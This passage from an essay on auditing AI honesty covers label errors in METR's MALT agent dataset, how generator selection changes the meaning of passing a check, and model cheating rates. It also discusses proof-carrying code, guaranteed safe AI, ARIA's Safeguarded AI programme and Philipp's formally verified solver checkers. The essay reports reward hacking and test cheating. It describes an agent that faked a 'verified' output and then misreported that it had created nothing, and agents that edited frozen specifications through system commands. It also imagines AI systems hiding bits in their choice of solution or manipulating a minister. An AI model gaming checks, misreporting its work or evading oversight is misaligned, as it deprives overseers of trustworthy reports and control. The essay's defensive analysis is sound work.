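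Labels for visible misconduct are easier to get, but even these contain errors. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, collects records of AI agents' runs. It includes 103 runs in which a model tried, unprompted, to bypass or ignore the limits of its task. Another 1,505 runs show behaviour that METR deliberately elicited, such as sabotage. METR checked 1,014 harmless runs by hand and presumed another 8,229 harmless without checking them. It expects about 6 per cent of the unchecked labels to be wrong.

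That is about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of unprompted cases of rule-breaking. If a perfect detector flagged all 490, anyone who trusted the labels would count them as false alarms. A worse detector that overlooked the same runs as the labellers would appear to do better. Researchers can avoid this by measuring false alarms only on the runs that METR checked by hand. Even then, many disputes about intent would remain, because the labels describe what the agents did, which a reader can see in the log.

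A deception detector trained on simple lies might still work on strategic deception, and Smith and his co-authors don't rule this out. But a company would want evidence of that before pausing a profitable model because of an alarm, and to get that evidence, someone has to find labelled cases of strategic deception.

### How selection changes the meaning of a pass

Even if an auditor could measure a proxy's errors accurately, the same error rates would have very different consequences depending on who chooses the answers. Suppose a check passes 99 per cent of honest answers and 5 per cent of misleading ones. If 1 per cent of answers are misleading, then out of 10,000 answers:

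- 9,900 are honest, and 9,801 of these pass;
- 100 are misleading, and 5 of these pass.

Five of the 9,806 answers that pass are misleading, or about 0.05 per cent. The check has made misleading answers about twenty times rarer.

Now suppose a generator offers only misleading answers and can try again whenever the check rejects one. If its attempts are independent, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so it needs 20 attempts on average. Every answer that passes is misleading, because the generator has offered nothing else. The check is exactly as accurate as before, with the same two pass rates. Intermediate mixtures give intermediate results:

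| Misleading share of answers offered | Misleading share of answers that pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 100% | 100% |

An auditor who has measured a check's errors on ordinary answers therefore can't promise that 99.95 per cent of passed answers will be honest. That figure depends on how many misleading answers the generator produces, which is part of what the auditor wants to find out.

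A record of rejections can help the auditor identify a misleading generator. The check rejects 1 per cent of honest answers and 95 per cent of misleading ones. Suppose one generator in 100 always gives misleading answers and the rest are always honest. After a single rejection, the chance that the generator is misleading rises from 1 per cent to about 49 per cent, and after two in a row it rises to about 99 per cent. A company that sends each rejected answer back for another try and looks only at what finally passes loses this evidence.

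This calculation also assumes that errors are independent. An honest system with an unusual style might fail the check every time, so repeated rejections are a reason to investigate and don't prove deception by themselves.

Developers can cause the same problem even when the generator isn't dishonest. If they use a check to train a model, misleading answers that pass earn the same reward as honest ones. Over many rounds, the model may learn to give more of the misleading answers that the check misses. The same can happen on a smaller scale if developers release whichever of several versions scores best on the check. An auditor therefore has good reason to keep at least one check out of both training and the choice of which version to release.

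### Passing a check without doing the task

*Reward hacking* is a familiar result of training on a check. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as models settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In an example from the Center for AI Safety, an agent asked to produce a 3D rendering might fake one with an image generator. A customer who looks only at the picture could accept it.

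In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often leading models do this. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

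The high rates are good evidence that a capable model can pass the test for a task while defeating its purpose. The low rates show that this is not inevitable, although we can't tell from the figures what OpenAI and Anthropic did differently. The rates measure cheating, which is related to deception but different from it. A model can take a shortcut and say so, which misleads no one, or do the work properly and still misreport how it did it.

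Cheating rates are proxies too, and they vary with the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's measure, of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 75 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Grok. The next lowest after Opus 5.5 was Muse Spark 1.3, at 39 per cent, so any OpenAI model on the list must have cheated at least that often. On Gray Swan's tracker, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The two lists may include different versions of the models, but someone choosing a model for unsupervised work would find Gray Swan's results for OpenAI much more reassuring than CheatBench's.

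## Accepting only outputs whose proof covers everything that matters

An auditor may not need to judge intent if a company accepts an AI system's output only with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification covering everything the company cares about. A harmful output would then fail the check, whether its author was honest, careless or hostile. This is the strongest way to avoid judging honesty, and it already works for some products. How widely it can be used depends on how much a specification can cover.

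### Proof-carrying code

The computer scientist George Necula developed this procedure in the late 1990s under the name *proof-carrying code*, so that a computer could safely run programs from strangers. It has four steps:

1. The receiver sets a policy, which is a formal specification that every incoming program must meet.
2. The producer, whom nobody has to trust, writes a program and a proof that the program meets the policy.
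3. The receiver runs a small, trusted checker on the program and the proof.
4. If the proof is valid for that program, the receiver runs it. Otherwise the receiver rejects it.

For example, the policy might allow a program to read a table of 100 entries, numbered 0 to 99, and no other memory. The producer sends a loop that adds up the entries. The proof shows that the counter starts at 0 and rises by one each time, and that the loop stops when the counter reaches 100, so the program reads only positions 0 to 99. If someone alters the program in transit so that it reads position 5,000, the proof no longer matches the program and the checker rejects it.

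If we put this in the form of an NP problem, the program is the proposed answer, the proof is the certificate, and the policy supplies the relation. The checker can be very small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions one that takes 300 lines of Python and can check any proof from the standard axioms of set theory.

The early policies covered narrow properties such as type safety, which prevents errors like treating text as a memory address. A program could meet the policy for the table and still add up the entries wrongly, because the policy didn't require correct addition.

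### From programs to AI systems

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this procedure to every powerful AI system. AI would discover the algorithms and write the code and the proofs, but never the proof checker. People would write the specifications with AI help. Chips would run only code that came with a suitable proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers would need proofs of safety to operate. They want hardware to enforce these rules partly because an AI system might persuade, bribe or blackmail any small group with the power to grant exceptions.

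Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it. This inference holds for a finite machine that has been described completely, since one could in principle check every state. But the proof might be too long for anyone to produce, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

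The argument also assumes that somebody has already written down the property to be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants an AI system that never lies must impose that requirement and run only versions that provably obey it, but they don't formally define lying.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework with three parts. They grade possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide:

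| Part | What it must supply | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of what the system's outputs would cause | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have audited, or a provably sound simplification of physical law |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | Rules in ordinary language that an AI system interprets | A handwritten formal definition of comprehensive safety |
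| Verifier | A proof that the system meets the specification within the model, or a reliable limit on the chance that it doesn't | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The world model is the main addition to proof-carrying code. A checker can evaluate a sorting program from its inputs and outputs, but whether advice does harm depends on what happens when somebody follows it. With a world model, the specification can refer to those outcomes, and verification doesn't require knowing what the system was trying to achieve.

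Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a specification is hard to write. To require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, its developers would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person receiving it. They could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. The researchers add that similar problems arise for a requirement that a system never lie. So the framework avoids the question of intent only where somebody can define acceptable outcomes without referring to intent.

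Specifying a whole system is sometimes easier than specifying its parts. Nobody has formally defined what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but engineers can formally require a car to keep a certain distance from pedestrians. Developers can also use a condition that guarantees safety but rejects some safe outputs, much as Christiano's checker could reject any program too hard to understand.

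### Where ARIA's programme stands

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for requiring powerful AI to act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

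The programme has since given up that aim. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general-purpose models to have many of the necessary abilities soon. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan by the new director, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The £18 million went to tools that help AI agents produce formal models and proofs.

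ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes a narrower set of applications than the original plan. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

This narrows the goal from guaranteeing the safety of AI systems to guaranteeing some of the things they make. But it is a sensible place to start, because software has exact rules and engineers can often specify what a secure program must not do. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

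### A working case

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of its code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. The design allows for agents that make mistakes or try to cheat. Philipp notes that his data can't distinguish honest errors from cheating, but the design doesn't depend on that distinction.

The agents built checkers for the answers of *solvers*, programs that search for solutions to logical problems. A security analyst often wants a formula to have no solution, for example because it describes a possible attack. If the solver reports that there is no solution, the analyst has nothing to inspect unless the solver also supplies a proof.

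Take a formula with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x were false, clause 1 would require y to be true and clause 2 would require it to be false. So x must be true. But then clause 3 requires y to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false, so the formula has no solution. The certificate lists these two steps and the clauses each one uses, in order. A checker can follow the list without searching. Certificates for larger formulas can be huge, and the longest in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes.

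The agents proved that whenever the checker accepts a certificate of this kind, the formula in the input file has no solution. They proved similar theorems for formulas that include arithmetic, and for problems in which a solver reports that no better solution exists. Most kinds of certificate have two checkers, one generated from a theory in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one verified with Verus. Verus relies on a solver, so the new checkers also certify every solver answer that their verification in Verus depends on.

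#### What remains trusted

Users of the system still have to trust:

- the specifications;
- the core of Isabelle, several compilers and the part of Verus that translates Rust code;
- programs that read the input and print the verdict;
- tools that stop agents from changing the specifications or hiding gaps in proofs.

People had to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, compared with about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. But the system also relies on nearly 10,000 lines of input, output and enforcement code that no proof fully covers and no person has fully reviewed. Philipp's agents tested the input programs heavily. For one of them, the original tests missed 15 of 18 deliberately introduced errors, and three of the missed errors could have led the checker to certify a false claim. The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

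Before the agents write a checker, a person checks that its specification matches the intent, and separate agents look for counterexamples. Software then *freezes* the specification by blocking the agents who write the checker from editing it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem with evidence, but can't change the text. Freezing prevents tampering, but it also preserves any mistakes the reviewers missed.

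#### How it performed

The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed for 20 software packages, in about the time Verus took to verify the packages. They also accepted 15,662 proofs from a different kind of solver. The packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so these results don't show how much outside software the method could handle.

The project also found faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One widely used checker accepted a "proof" that the formula (a or b) and (not a or b) has no solution, although the proof contained no reasoning and b = 1 satisfies the formula.

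Philipp then attacked his own system. The verified checkers rejected all five false certificates, but the surrounding tools failed to stop two of three edits to frozen specifications. An agent could make those edits with an ordinary system command instead of the editing tool. The tools also missed all seven tests that checked nothing.

In an earlier trial, one AI agent told to attack the system changed the code that prints the verdict, so that it could display "verified" for a rejected proof. Verus still verified the altered program, because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the code that displayed it. In its final report, the agent said it had created nothing. Philipp's fixes now stop every attack in his catalogue, though he wrote them for those attacks. The enforcement tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

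### The coverage test

To judge whether a proof makes intent irrelevant, list everything that matters to the user, cross out what the proof guarantees, and ask what a hostile generator could do with the rest. The three tasks below leave very different remainders:

| Task | What the proof guarantees | What may matter but be missing |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solver's answer of "no solution" | The formula that the checker read has no solution | Whether it is the user's formula; running time; whether the software leaks the formula |
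| Sorting routine | If the routine finishes, it returns the same numbers in order | Whether it finishes; running time; memory use; changes to other data |
| Policy recommendation | The plan meets the stated targets in the model | Whether the model is accurate; goals and options left out; the recommendation's influence on its reader |

#### A SAT solver's answer

A valid proof may be about the wrong problem. Philipp gave a new solver called Sundance a file that assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed x = 2. The remaining problem has the solution x = 2. But Sundance ignored the withdrawal, combined the two assumptions, and answered that there was no solution. Its proof was correct for the combined problem, so Philipp's verified checker accepted it. To avoid this, the checker has to read the user's original file instead of relying on the solver's version.

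The software that does the checking can also misbehave without violating its theorem, which guarantees only that an accepted formula has no solution. A checker would still satisfy the theorem if it rejected valid proofs whenever it met a hidden trigger, or if it sent a copy of each confidential formula to an outsider. Philipp didn't build either checker, but points out that only a review of the specification would catch such behavior.

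If the answer is a solution rather than a proof that none exists, the generator may be able to choose which solution to give. Suppose a formula encodes the rules for a hospital's staff rota and has 1,024 solutions. Every solution obeys the rules, but the generator could choose the one that gives a favoured doctor the most weekends off. It could also use its choice to pass on ten bits of hidden information, since 1,024 is 2^10.

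A user can deal with most of these gaps by ordinary means, such as a time limit, a computer with no network connection and a rule for choosing among solutions. The remaining gaps are few enough to list.

#### A sorting routine

A specification that compares only the input and output lists doesn't cover anything else the routine does. The routine might sort a shop's prices correctly but also erase the customers' addresses. In ACSL, a language for specifying C programs, a programmer can rule this out with a *frame condition*, which limits the memory a routine may change. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes ACSL's separate clauses for showing that loops end. Without such a clause, a routine that runs forever can meet the specification, because it never returns a wrong list.

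Speed matters too, because two sorting methods can return the same list but take very different amounts of time. For a list of a million numbers, a simple method that compares every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good one needs about 20 million. At a billion comparisons a second, the simple method takes more than eight minutes and the good one takes a fiftieth of a second.

Each of these gaps has a formal remedy, and AI can help to write it. Wang and colleagues' system writes C programs and their specifications together, then tests whether the proved specification still contains substantive requirements from the request. It passed both the proof check and this test on 44.5 to 80 per cent of tasks across three benchmarks. But somebody still has to notice when a clause is missing. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that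 two lists share. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", although a program could meet it by always returning an empty list.

#### A policy recommendation

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system how to distribute a vaccine to 12 regions. The specification requires a plan that costs at most £40 million and, according to a model of demand and transport, supplies every region within 30 days. The system recommends a plan and proves that it meets both conditions. Ammann lists vaccine supply as a possible application and describes the guarantees for such planning tools as relative to a formal model.

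A system could mislead the ministry without forging this proof. Among the plans that meet the conditions, it can choose one that suits its own aims. It can leave out a cheaper plan, make the alternatives sound unattractive, or write a commentary that encourages the minister to check less carefully next time, and every sentence could still be true. The recommendation may also change people's behavior. If they travel to a region that will get the vaccine early, for example, the demand forecast would be wrong.

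The ministry can add to the specification by asking for the cheapest plan and a proof that none is cheaper. The system can then no longer hide a plan that is cheaper according to the model. If the ministry accepts only the plan and the proof, with no commentary, the system also has far less opportunity to persuade anyone. Both precautions are valuable, but excluding commentary removes the explanation that the minister may need in order to question the plan.

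A clause requiring that the recommendation not mislead its reader would bring back the original problem, because to check it the ministry would need a formal definition of misleading and a model of what the minister would come to believe. Unlike the sorting routine's missing items, which are further facts about a program, the recommendation's missing items include the thing the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

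### Whether the model matches the world

Critics doubt that anyone can prove a safety property of an AI system acting in the real world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a practical AI system would stay close to its original goal.

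Errors in ordinary models are a more immediate problem than revisions to physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with perfect physical laws, nobody could work out whether a molecule is poisonous without knowing facts about human cells. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't make a world model safe to act on. Mistakes in what a system observes, remembers or predicts can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

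Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. Suppose a plan provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The plan will then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37 per cent if ε is 0.1 per cent, and about 99 per cent if ε is 0.001 per cent. So an imperfect model can still support a guarantee, but the guarantee's strength depends heavily on ε, which has to come from evidence about the world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work on learning models whose error can be measured. Such measurements help most when the system will operate in conditions like those in which they were made.

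Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include a set of possible human reactions, and that the verifier show that the plan is safe for all of them. This avoids predicting what a particular person will do. But if the set is too small, it may leave out the reaction that matters. If it includes a minister who might believe anything and act on it, hardly any recommendation could pass.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans to take control would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because causing a disaster may take less knowledge than ruling one out, just as a burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window while the owner has to know about all of them. Even if a dangerous system contained an accurate model, people might not be able to read it.

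Their broadest reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then dispute the assumptions, and engineers can monitor whether they still hold and switch to a backup system when they don't. Engineering also shows that a model can be useful without being proved accurate. The researchers note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent. But the comparison with bridges is limited, because a hostile AI system might search for whatever its designers left out of the model.

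### What partial specifications can rule out

A specification can prevent serious harm without covering everything. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is quite easy to formally specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add the examples of DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted places. None of these safeguards needs a definition of honesty, and each would restrict a deceptive system as much as an honest one.

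The best evidence comes from HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that its formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attack by security testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Even much weaker specifications can help. Lahiri reports that when language models wrote conditions that the outputs of Java programs should meet, those conditions caught about one in eight of the hundreds of real faults in a benchmark.

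These guarantees also depend on what the model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore extend the proofs to the hardware, including sensors that detect tampering.

Ruling out one kind of harm may also lead a hostile system to try another. A verified login can stop an AI system from entering a computer without a password, but the system might persuade an employee to log in for it. The company would still need a separate way to judge what the system tells its staff.
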